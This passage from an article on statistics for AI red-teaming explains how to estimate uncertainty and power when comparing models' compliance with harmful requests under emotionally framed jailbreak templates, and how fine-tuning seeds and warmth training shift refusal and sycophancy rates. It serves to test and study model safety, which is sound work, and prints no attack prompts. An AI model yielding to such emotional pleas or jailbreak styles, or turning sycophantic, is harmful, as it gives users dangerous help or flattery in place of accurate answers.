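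Some published intervals cover even less of the uncertainty, because they account only for reruns of the same tasks. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on computer tasks. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. Once the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

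### One template shared by every request

Clustering the answers by request doesn't account for the quirks of a shared template, because the template links answers to different requests.

Suppose a tester writes *T* templates for one emotion, puts each of *n* requests into every template and collects *r* answers to each resulting prompt. We can write each label, 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, as the overall rate plus four deviations:

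- The template effect is how far this template's average rate lies from the average over all such templates.
- The request effect is how far this request's average rate lies from the average over all such requests.
- The interaction is how much better or worse this request does in this template than the two effects predict.
- The sampling deviation is the difference between this particular answer's label and the prompt's long-run rate.

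Each deviation has its own variance, written σ². The measured rate is an average over all *nTr* answers, but that average contains only *T* different template effects, so their contribution to its variance is σ²_template/*T*. It contains *n* request effects, *nT* interactions and *nTr* sampling deviations. The variances add up if the deviations are uncorrelated, so the variance of the measured rate is

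σ²_template/*T* + σ²_request/*n* + σ²_interaction/(*nT*) + σ²_sampling/(*nTr*).

Only the last term contains *r*, so more repeats can't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of templates, the choice of requests or the way particular templates suit particular requests. More requests reduce every term except the first, which only more templates can reduce.

For a numerical example, take variances of 0.0016 for templates, 0.04 for requests, 0.0144 for the interaction and 0.034 for sampling. The typical deviation is the square root of each variance, so templates typically differ from their average by 4 percentage points and requests by 20. The four variances add up to 0.09, which is the variance of a yes-or-no label when the overall rate is 10% (0.1 × 0.9). The formula then gives these standard errors:

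| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One template, 200 requests, one answer each | 200 | 4.5 points |
| One template, 200 requests, ten answers each | 2,000 | 4.3 points |
| One template, 2,000 requests, one answer each | 2,000 | 4.1 points |
| Ten templates, 200 requests, one answer each | 2,000 | 2.0 points |

In the first design, the variance is 0.0016 + 0.0002 + 0.000072 + 0.00017, or about 0.00204, and the template accounts for 78% of it. Even unlimited answers to the same prompts would only reduce the standard error from about 4.5 points to 4.3. Spreading the same 2,000 answers over ten templates would more than halve the standard error.

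The ordinary formula, √(0.1 × 0.9/200), gives 2.1 points for the first design, less than half the correct figure. The formula would be right if the tester drew a separate template at random for each of the 200 requests, because the template effects would then average out across requests.

### How much templates vary in practice

The template variance in this example is made up, and real values differ widely. Maple and colleagues used three templates against Mistral 7B, which succeeded 53%, 55% and 69% of the time. The standard deviation of these rates is 8.7 points, and about 7 points remain after subtracting the most that interaction and sampling could contribute. Three templates give only a rough estimate, and these came from an automated attack and were not emotional pleas.

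By contrast, the five stressful stories tested by Kuznetsov and colleagues had success rates between 3.23% and 4.19%. Each rate came from 2,600 answers, and even if the stories were equally effective, chance could produce a spread nearly that wide. The template variance may therefore be small when the texts are similar and the overall rate is low.

Other kinds of tests vary just as much. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined a score that researchers get by wrapping each test item in a fixed text and reading models' internal states. It calculated a reliability coefficient, which would be 1 if the scores ranked the models without error. With one wrapper and one set of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

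Messing found the opposite on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score, and the prompt's wording for only 2.7%. But that analysis left out a fifth wording, which mistakenly omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. Including it and scoring the resulting cut-off answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

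In Messing's safety example, based on an MLCommons benchmark, wording also accounted for under 0.5% of the variance, but this was the wording of the judge's instructions, so the figure doesn't show that the wording of a user's plea matters little. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the four-term formula leaves out this source of error.

### Estimating the four variances

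A tester can estimate the variances from a pilot study that puts every request into every template and collects at least two answers to each prompt. With ten templates, 200 requests and two answers per prompt, the calculation has four steps:

1. Calculate the variance between the two labels for each prompt and average it over the prompts. This estimates the sampling variance, 0.034 in the example.
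2. Average the two labels for each prompt, then subtract the parts that the template's and the request's average rates predict. The variance of what remains should be about 0.0314, which is the interaction variance plus half the sampling variance. Subtracting 0.017 leaves 0.0144.
3. Calculate the variance between the ten template averages. This should be about 0.00176, which includes 0.0314/200 from interaction and sampling. Subtracting that leaves 0.0016.
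4. Calculate the variance between the 200 request averages. This should be about 0.0431, which includes 0.0314/10 from interaction and sampling. Subtracting that leaves 0.04.

With only one answer per prompt, the tester can't separate the interaction variance from the sampling variance, so the first two steps are impossible. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) had this limitation in a similar design with five factors. The tester can still calculate the standard error for the same design, since with *r* = 1 the formula needs only the sum of the two variances, but can't predict how much repeats would help.

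The subtraction can also give a negative variance estimate, especially when there are few templates. Researchers usually report it as zero. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) warns that such a zero means the design can't distinguish the factor from noise, and that the factor may still have an effect.

Statistical software can estimate all four variances at once with a mixed model, which treats templates and requests as random draws and fits the size of each kind of deviation. Messing used lme4, a package for the programming language R. In its notation, the random terms for an emotional test would be (1|template) + (1|request) + (1|template:request), and the residual would be the sampling variance. The software can also handle tests that lack some combinations of template and request, where the four steps don't directly apply.

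A standard linear mixed model treats labels as ordinary numbers, although they can only be 0 or 1. Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which work with the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. These models fit yes-or-no data better and often give narrower intervals, but they need more assumptions. Their variances are also on the log-odds scale, so a tester can't put them directly into the four-term formula. When Messing tried both approaches on MMLU, differences between questions accounted for the largest share of the variance, 72.2% with the linear model and 71.4% with the log-odds model.

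The bootstrap can estimate the standard error without fitting a model, but resampling individual answers would break up the groups that share a template or request. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analysed a better method, which for this test would work as follows:

1. Draw *T* templates at random from the *T* in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Separately draw *n* requests in the same way.
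3. Collect the answers for every combination of the drawn templates and requests, and calculate their success rate.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting rates estimates the standard error.

The pigeonhole bootstrap resamples templates and requests separately, so a template drawn twice and a request drawn three times contribute their shared answers six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains this with a similar example. In our design with ten templates and one answer per prompt, resampling individual answers would give a standard error of about 0.7 points on average. The pigeonhole bootstrap would give about 2.0, which is close to the correct figure.

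McCullagh proved earlier that no bootstrap can be exactly right for such data. The pigeonhole version usually overestimates the variance slightly, because it counts the interaction and sampling noise nearly three times. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to more than two factors, so a tester could also resample several judges.

With few templates, however, the pigeonhole bootstrap can give too small a standard error. On average, it misses 1/*T* of the template variance, which is a tenth with ten templates and half with two. With one template, it misses all the template variance because every resample contains the same text. It also can't estimate the uncertainty of a test with no successes, because every resample will have none.

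A mixed model can't estimate the template variance from one template. A tester with only one template must take that variance from another study or limit the claim to that template. Even ten templates give an imprecise estimate of the variance, so an interval based on them should extend somewhat more than 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

### When templates are fixed

The template term belongs in the formula only if the claim covers templates outside the test. If users are copying one particular plea from a website and a company wants to know how often it works, the tester should treat that text as fixed and leave out the template variance, because the claim is only about that text. Similarly, a company that wants to correct its model's failures on 200 specific requests can treat those requests as fixed.

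These choices change the standard error even though the data stay the same. The next table applies the illustrative variances to 200 requests in one template.

| What the rate is meant to describe | One answer per prompt | Ten answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 requests in this template | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Similar requests in this template | 2.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Similar requests in similar templates | 4.5 points | 4.3 points |

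Ten repeats cut the standard error by more than two-thirds for the narrowest claim but barely change it for the broadest. A paper that reports the 0.4-point standard error while claiming that fear in general weakens refusals would understate its uncertainty about tenfold.

Messing treats wordings as sampled, but models and temperatures as fixed, because testers choose models and temperatures deliberately and want to know about each one. The same reasoning suggests treating emotions as fixed and the templates within each emotion as sampled. Fear and anger are separate subjects of study, while two fearful paragraphs are usually interchangeable examples of fear. Panda and Rai's eleven styles have one template each, so they provide only one sample of fearful wording.

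Templates count as a sample only if they plausibly represent the wider set. If a tester tries 50 pleas and keeps the five that work best, the formula will still give a standard error, but the average success rate will be too high for pleas in general. Messing also requires all wordings to keep the same task and answer format. A plea that tells the model to skip its warnings changes the task, so the tester should report it separately.

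## How many requests, wordings and repeats a comparison needs

Two equally robust models could differ by chance as much as A and B did when they complied with 10 and 5 of 100 requests. To calculate how often this would happen, suppose at first that each model got its own random draw of requests, that the tester worded each one separately and that the judge made no mistakes. The variances of the two rates then add up, and the standard error of the difference is

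√(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points.

The observed difference of 5 points is 1.35 standard errors. Tests of two equally robust models would show a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 18% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually claim a difference only when it is below 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.3 to +12.3 points, so B could be much more robust than A or slightly less robust.

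Chouldechova and colleagues treat a significance test as the minimum for comparing two attack success rates, since the rates must also estimate comparable quantities. The test applies only to the two finished models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained the same way can still differ, so the test can't show that one training method is better than another.

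### Separate requests for each model

A tester can calculate the necessary number of requests before running anything. The calculation needs a target for power, which is the probability that the test will detect a real difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%. If the true rates are *a* and *b*, with average *m*, each model needs

*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*a* − *b*)²

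requests. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For rates of 10% and 5%, the two terms in the brackets are 0.730 and 0.312, so *n* = 1.086/0.0025, or about 435 requests per model. With 100 requests per model, the test had only about a 27% chance of detecting this difference.

Lower attack success rates take far more prompts to compare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes 4,670 prompts per model. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect that difference about 23% of the time, and HarmBench, with 400, about 19%. Of the eight test sets Kaur examined, none reached 80% power at a rate of 1%, but half did at 8%. These results depend on assumed rates, because companies publish few exact ones.

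### The same requests for both models

Most testers send the same requests to both models, which allows a paired comparison. A request that both models refuse, or that both comply with, doesn't show which is more robust. McNemar's test therefore uses only the requests where one model complies and the other refuses. If the models are equally robust, each is equally likely to be the one that complies. The exact p-value is the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these requests did.

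*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on only 20 tasks. One method was right and the other wrong on eight tasks, and the reverse happened on one. Nine tosses of a fair coin would split 8–1 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, so the difference is significant at the 5% level despite the small sample.

For models A and B, the result depends on how many of the same requests they both complied with.

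| Both complied | Only A | Only B | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.063 |

Even if every request that B complied with was among the ten that A complied with, the p-value would be above 5%, so the labels from this test can't establish a difference.

A larger paired test could. Suppose that A alone complies with 6% of requests, B alone with 1% and both with another 4%, which again gives rates of 10% and 5%. Writing *d* for the share of disagreements (7%) and *δ* for the difference (5%), the number of shared requests is

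*n* = [1.96 √*d* + 0.84 √(*d* − *δ*²)]² / *δ*².

The terms in the brackets are 0.519 and 0.219, which gives about 220 shared requests, half as many as before. With only about 15 disagreements on average, the exact version of McNemar's test has slightly less power, about 78%.

The saving depends on the overlap. If A and B complied with the same requests no more often than chance predicts, *d* would be 14% and the tester would again need nearly 440 requests. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the saving in 40 comparisons among five open models on reasoning and knowledge tests. In the median comparison, pairing cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that corrects the variance of a single model's score for the overlap without accounting for the fact that the difference involves two models. This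 shortcut gives about half the right number, or roughly 100 requests for A and B.

Repeating each request can also help, because some disagreements are only due to chance. In an example from Miller, a paired test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Repeats make the most sense when a tester has few requests and the answers to each vary a lot.

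### What recent paired safety tests could detect

A hundred shared requests can be enough when the difference is large. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals a guardrail is responsible for, paired 100 prompts with decoy versions in each comparison and applied exact McNemar tests. GPT-4o mini's attack success rate fell from 54% to 1% in one comparison, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 42% to 17% in another. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. For one attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, both rates were zero, so there were no differing pairs to test.

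*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use images, reports that the smallest difference its tests could detect with 313 shared prompts and 80% power was 6 to 10 points, depending on the model. One observed effect was right at that limit, so the paper treats it as inconclusive. The same test would often have missed the 5-point difference between A and B.

### Overlapping intervals and very low counts

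To compare two models, a tester should calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their rates. Readers often check whether the models' separate intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. If two independent rates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping at a difference of 3.9 standard errors, but the difference becomes significant at 2.8. For example, if model A complies with 30 of 300 requests and model B with 15 of another 300, their Wilson intervals are 7.1–13.9% and 3.1–8.1%. These overlap, yet the p-value for the difference is about 0.02. Separate intervals also don't account for pairing, which can make the difference much more certain than either rate.

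A count of zero can make a model look safer than the data justify. Suppose model A complies with 2 of 200 requests and model B with none. If the models are equally robust, each of the two successful attacks is about equally likely to have been on either model. Both would be on A about a quarter of the time and both on B another quarter, so the p-value is about 0.5. If B never complies, a paired test gives a p-value below 5% only when A complies with at least six requests.

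### Shared templates

Sending the same templates to both models cancels any effect a template has equally on both. If a fearful template adds four points to both models' rates, the difference between them stays the same. But one model may be especially vulnerable to particular templates. Suppose a template about a dying parent gives rates of 14% for A and 5% for B, and one about a lost job gives 6% for both. Testing more requests with the first template would measure its 9-point gap more precisely but would not reveal that the gap disappears with the second.

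The four-term variance formula for a single rate also works for the difference between two models, if each term uses the variance of that difference. If a source of variation has variance σ² in each model and its effects on the two models have a correlation of *c*, its variance in the difference is 2σ²(1 − *c*). In the earlier illustration, templates typically moved one model's rate by 4 points, so with a correlation of 0.75 between A and B, they would typically move the difference by 2.8 points. If a comparison used only one template to estimate the difference for fearful templates in general, its standard error would be at least 2.8 points, and a 5-point difference could not be significant with any number of requests.

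Kotawala found the same problem with subjects in MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Two neighbouring models on its leaderboard differed by 6.6 points. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect that gap. But the gap came mostly from certain subjects, and accounting for this raised the number needed to 13,621, more than the test contains.

Studies often have too few templates to estimate such a tendency. *AfriSyCo* (2026), which tested how assertive wording changes models' answers about African-language content, used 100 questions and three families of prompts. It calculated its main intervals by resampling the questions, keeping all the answers to each question together, and limited its claims to those three families. It also resampled the families as a check, but warned that three are too few to draw conclusions about other prompts.

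### Lower, less affected or no worse

Three claims can sound alike in a report on emotional pressure:

- B has a lower success rate than A under emotional framing.
- Emotional framing raises B's rate less than A's.
- B's rate is not higher than A's by more than a stated margin.

The calculations so far apply to the claim of a lower rate. To show that emotion affects B less, a tester needs rates for the plain requests too, preferably with neutral text of the same form. The quantity to estimate is a difference of differences:

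(A emotional − A plain) − (B emotional − B plain).

Suppose both models comply with 5% of plain requests, and that emotional framing raises A's rate to 10% and leaves B's at 5%. If each of the four rates is measured on separate requests, the label variances add up to 0.2325. Detecting the 5-point difference between the models' rises then takes 7.85 × 0.2325/0.0025, or about 730 requests per rate, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² calculated from unrounded values. The total is 2,920 answers, compared with 870 for showing that B's emotional rate is lower than A's. If the rises differ by only 2.5 points, the tester needs about four times as many requests.

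When all conditions use the same requests, the tester can calculate the difference of differences for each request and then average the results. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) did this in a study of whether harmful examples in a prompt make models misbehave on unrelated questions. In its sports test, an instruction to imitate the examples raised misbehaviour from 1.6% to 53.9% when the examples were harmful, and left it at zero when they were safe. The difference of differences was 52.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 39.8 to 64.1 from resampling the questions. Emotional framings usually have much smaller effects, so measuring them takes many more questions.

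Simulation is useful for planning a test with several sources of variation. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) used variances from a pilot to simulate 1,000 data sets for each candidate sample size. The estimated power, which is the share of simulated data sets with a significant difference of differences, was 93% with 456 attacks and 97% with 608.

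When models start from different attack success rates, which one shows the larger increase can depend on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Using GPT-4.1's rewrites of the HarmBench requests, Panda and Rai report that the rate rose from 0.5% to 25.5% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 35.5% to 74.0% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Qwen's increase is larger in percentage points, but Llama's is larger as a ratio.

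| Measure of the increase | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | More affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25.0 | 38.5 | Qwen |
| Ratio of the rates | 51 | 2.1 | Llama |
| Ratio of the odds | 68 | 5.2 | Llama |

These rates probably count success in any of eleven styles, so they show how the scale matters but don't measure how much one emotional message changes compliance. Llama's ratio is also very imprecise because its plain rate comes from a single success in 200 requests.

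Percentage points suit a company that wants to know how many more harmful answers its users will get. Odds more closely reflect how a model picks its first word. In the earlier example, a plea that raised the score of "Okay" by 0.8 increased its probability from 27% to 45% at a temperature of 1.0. The same rise in score would increase a probability of 2% to only 4.3%. The plea has the same effect on the odds in both cases, but measured in percentage points, the model with the lower starting rate looks far more resistant. A tester should choose the scale in advance and publish all four rates.

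To claim that model B is no worse than model A, the tester has to set a margin, such as 2 percentage points, before seeing the results. The test succeeds if the upper end of the 90% interval for B's rate minus A's is below the margin. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at the upper end, the only end that matters here. If both models' true compliance rate is 5%, a 2-point margin takes about 1,470 separate requests per model. If both models get the same requests, and each complies with 2% that the other refuses, it takes about 620 requests.

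Failing to find a difference doesn't show that A is no worse than B. In the original test with 100 requests, A's rate wasn't significantly higher than B's, but the 90% interval for the difference extends to about 11 points. The test therefore can't establish the claim even with a generous margin of 10 points.

In a similar comparison in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the model responded appropriately in 84% (± 6%) of long conversations about child safety without a system prompt, compared with 89% (± 5%) for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's results as within the margin of error of recent models. If the margins are 95% intervals from independent conversations, the difference is 5 points, with an interval of −2.8 to +12.8. The result is compatible with no decline and with a decline of more than 10 points.

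On single harmful requests, by contrast, the card shows a clear difference. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of requests, compared with 96.34% (± 0.16%) for Claude Opus 5. The gap of 1.67 points is more than twice the combined margin of about 0.75 points. Under the same assumptions, these margins correspond to roughly 3,600 and 53,000 answers. If many of those answers share a prompt, the real margins would be wider. For example, the card's new test of influence operations draws its 160 conversations from 16 scenarios, ten from each.

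Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, were more cautious about an inconclusive safety result. They tested whether training a model on its own answers made it refuse fewer harmful requests. A test with 10 prompts suggested a 10-point drop in the refusal rate, or one changed refusal, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repeats of the measurement then gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. They concluded that any change was smaller than about 11 points, but did not claim that there was none.

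The margin determines what "no worse" means. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found two conditions equivalent because the 90% interval for their difference, −3.4 to +8.2 points, was within its bounds. A reader who considers an 8-point difference important would not call them equivalent. The margin also has to fit the claim. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) preregistered a margin for simple comparisons between participants and had to rescale it for a difference of differences.

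### Eleven styles on sixteen models

With eleven styles and sixteen models, Panda and Rai's study allows 176 comparisons with plain requests. If style had no effect on any model, tests at the 5% level would give about 9 false alarms on average (176 × 0.05 = 8.8). Because the comparisons share requests and the answers to plain requests, false alarms would tend to occur together, so one study might have none and another 20.

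The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 176 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.00028 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but detecting the same effect with 80% power takes about two and a half times as many requests, or about 550 instead of 220 for the paired comparison of A and B.

Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/176, the next with 0.05/175 and so on, and stops at the first one above its cutoff. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and is designed to keep the average share of false alarms among the reported differences below 5%. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/176, and reports that difference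 and all those with smaller p-values. For rank 20, the cutoff is about 0.0057.

Holm's method is better for a claim that a particular style weakens a particular model, because a single false alarm would make that claim wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg method suits a search for styles to test again. Rankings of models need correction too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guardrail models on 1,445 shared prompts. Ten models form 45 pairs, so running McNemar's test on each pair without correction would give about two false alarms if all ten were equally good.

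Reporting only the best style's success rate tends to overstate it, and these corrections don't fix the estimate. Suppose all eleven styles have a true success rate of 10%, and the tester tries each on a separate set of 100 requests. The highest of the eleven measured rates will average nearly 15%. Using the same requests for every style reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Panda and Rai's headline increase of 57 points is the largest of 96 increases across models, request collections and methods. Chance alone couldn't produce an increase that large from 200 requests, but repeating the test on the same model would probably give a smaller one. To avoid the bias, a tester can choose the best style on half of the requests and measure its success rate on the other half.

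Corrections work only if the tester counts every comparison, including those that looked uninteresting, and a plan written beforehand makes it possible to do so. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which studied how writing style affects automated decisions on complaints, labelled each claim as confirmatory, secondary, post hoc or exploratory. Its researchers stored five plans and two amendments in a dated record before the relevant data existed. They also disclosed that they had skipped a planned extension and corrected an error in a planned calculation, and they published the results of both versions.

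The plan should also say when to stop testing. A tester who keeps adding requests until the p-value falls below 5% will eventually find a false difference between many pairs of equally robust models. Kotawala describes a test that allows continuous checking, but on MMLU-Pro it needed 2.15 times as many questions as a fixed-size test.

### A plan for 2,000 calls per model

Suppose a tester can make 2,000 calls to each of models A and B and wants to compare them under fearful framing in general. Assume that each model has the four variances from the earlier illustration and that sampling is independent between models. Assume also that the two models' deviations correlate at 0.75 for templates, 0.8 for requests and 0.5 for the interaction. The variances for the difference are then 0.0008 for templates, 0.016 for requests, 0.0144 for the interaction and 0.068 for sampling. The next table shows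 what several ways of allocating the calls would achieve.

| Fearful prompts for each model | Standard error of the difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 200 requests, 10 answers each | 3.1 points | 8.8 points |
| 1 template, 2,000 requests, 1 answer each | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| 10 templates, 40 requests, 5 answers each | 2.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 10 templates, 200 requests, 1 answer each | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |

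Larsen's advice to collect at least three answers per prompt helps when the goal is to label individual requests. Here, three answers per prompt would limit the comparison to about 67 requests in ten templates and raise the standard error from 1.4 to 1.9 points.

The last design in the table is the best of the four for comparing the models' rates, but it can't show how much fear contributes, because it has no neutral prompts. A plan that covers both questions could work as follows:

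1. Write ten fearful templates and a neutral counterpart of the same length and layout for each. Draw 180 requests from a stated source.
2. Assign each request at random to five of the ten template pairs, so that every pair gets 90 requests. Send both models the same 900 fearful and 900 neutral prompts once each, at the settings that users encounter.
3. Use the remaining 200 calls to repeat 100 fearful and 100 neutral prompts, chosen at random. With a sampling variance of 0.034, about 14 of these 200 pairs of answers would disagree, which gives a rough check on that variance.
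4. Grade the answers without showing the judge which model wrote them. Have people label a random sample from each model under each framing.
5. Calculate the difference between A and B for each prompt, then use a method that treats both requests and templates as samples.

With the assumed variances, the standard error of the difference between A's and B's fearful rates is 1.6 points. With 80% power, the test would detect a difference of 4.5 points, slightly less than the 5 points between A and B. If the models were equally robust, there would also be about an 80% chance of showing that one is less than 4 points worse than the other.

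The difference of differences would have a standard error of about 1.8 points if the gaps between the models under the two framings had a correlation of 0.5. The test could then detect a difference of about 5 points in how much fear raises the two models' rates. A tester who cares only about which model complies less often can skip the neutral prompts and use the last design in the table.

These numbers depend on the assumed variances and correlations. Before starting the full comparison, the tester can replace those assumptions with rough estimates from a pilot on a few dozen other requests. If the pilot shows that templates matter more than expected, the tester can write 20 template pairs and still assign each request to five of them, without making more calls.

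### What to report

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI companies and found only one harm rate with an exact count of harmful results and an exact total. None described how much related answers tend to agree. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, for example, reports 4 harmful results for 328 prompts, but the company sampled five answers to each prompt. Readers can calculate how many prompts failed at least once, but not how often a single answer was harmful.

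A report on two models under emotional pressure should therefore include:

- the main claim, the scale and any margin, with the date on which the tester fixed them;
- the source of the requests and how the tester selected them;
- the numbers of requests, templates and answers per prompt, and the rule for combining several attempts;
- the model versions, system prompts, temperatures and dates of the runs;
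- the number of successes and the total for each model under each framing, including the neutral one;
- the number of prompts on which both models complied, only A did, only B did and neither did;
- the difference with its 95% interval, and whether the interval accounts for other requests and other templates;
- the smallest difference the test could detect with 80% power, calculated before the main run;
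- every comparison the tester made, and the method of correction;
- the judge, its instructions and its error rates for each model and framing;
- the label for every answer, with codes for the request and template, so that others can redo the analysis without seeing the harmful text.

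## Comparing training methods across training runs

A paired test on enough requests can show that model B complies less often than model A. That result isn't enough for a developer who wants to copy B's training, because repeating the training with a new seed would produce a different model. Teams that follow the same recipe may also choose different minor settings, such as the number of passes through the data.

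The unit to count is therefore the training run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) follows this rule in its statistics. It treats checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in one run, as repeated measurements of that run. If a tester has *R* runs of a method and tries each on *n* separately drawn prompts, the variance of the average success rate is

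σ²_run/*R* + σ²_label/(*Rn*),

where σ²_run is the variance between the runs' true rates and σ²_label is the variance of a single yes-or-no label. Say the true rates average 10% and typically lie 3.7 percentage points from that average. One run tested on 500 prompts then gives a standard error of 3.9 points, and testing it on 5,000 prompts lowers this only to 3.7. Two runs with 250 prompts each give 2.9.

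*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared training recipes on the assumption that rerunning each one would give the same score. When the team changed only the training seed, scores varied about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar.

### The same fine-tuning with five seeds

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this effect varies when nothing important about the training changes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Each collection had 14,624 pairs and no safety-related questions.

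They trained every combination of model and data with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from training Llama on its own answers to the same questions. They tested the checkpoints at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test with ten requests in each of 44 categories. A version of Mistral 7B judged whether each answer gave substantial help.

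Fine-tuning on the original answers made both models considerably more compliant, but how much more depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama trained for four passes through Dolly complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so the gap includes sampling noise, but with 440 requests, sampling alone would separate the highest and lowest of five scores by less than 5 points on average.

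The seed could also change a study's conclusions. Llama complied more on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run might have concluded the opposite. Mistral showed no clear effect of temperature. Training Llama on its own answers raised compliance much less than training it on the original answers, which suggests that the new content causes most of the increase.

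By contrast, when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on Alpaca with five seeds, the resulting models complied less often on average than the original, though their scores varied widely. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning.

Their advice to other researchers is to:

- change one thing at a time;
- report all training and generation settings;
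- estimate the uncertainty from several runs before calling a model safer or a safeguard more effective;
- test the settings that users can choose;
- measure how harmful the compliant answers are.

The last point came from a check on hate speech, in which two models complied with the same request for insults but their answers scored 0.04 and 0.90 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Fraser and colleagues also ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

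The study covers small models, one learning rate and one English test. The paper calls both open models instruction-tuned but links to the versions released without that training, so it is unclear how much safety training they had before fine-tuning. The spread is also uncertain because there were only five runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Even with more seeds, the results would still depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of safety test and judge.

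### Warmth training and other recent studies

A study can collect a large number of answers from very few training runs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on conversations with answers rewritten to be warmer. The warm models' factual error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and 11.9 points higher when users expressed sadness. They refused harmful requests from AdvBench about as often as the originals did.

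The analysis used 439,792 answers, but these came from five original models and one warmth-trained version of each. The regression adjusts for differences between these models, so its very small p-values don't account for variation between training runs. Errors rose in all five models, which is better evidence than the p-values and would happen by chance one time in 32 if warmth training had no effect. But we can't tell how much a second warmth-trained GPT-4o would differ from the first.

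Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes the decline in reliability. They fine-tuned three models on conversations from the same source, with either the original answers or warm rewrites, and training on the original answers did about as much damage as training on the rewrites. Ibrahim and colleagues had used cold rewrites as their control, and found that training on these did little or no damage in three models.

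In their main results, Shi and colleagues report one score for each model and training set, without showing how scores vary across seeds. On their safety test, the share of safe answers was 5 points lower after warm training than after ordinary training for Llama, 3 points lower for DeepSeek and 2 points higher for Qwen. If we treat each model as one observation, the average difference is −2 points, with a 95% interval of about −11 to +7. The data are compatible with warmth weakening safety, strengthening it or having no effect.

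Several other studies repeated training with three seeds. *DACE* (2026) compared two safety training methods on Qwen 2.5 7B. Their average attack success rates on one test differed by 12.8 points, and the standard deviations between seeds were 1.6 and 0.7 points. That gives an interval of roughly 10 to 16 points for the difference, so three runs were enough to detect a difference this large and stable. On a test of harmless requests, the methods differed by 0.03 points, which *DACE* treats as noise.

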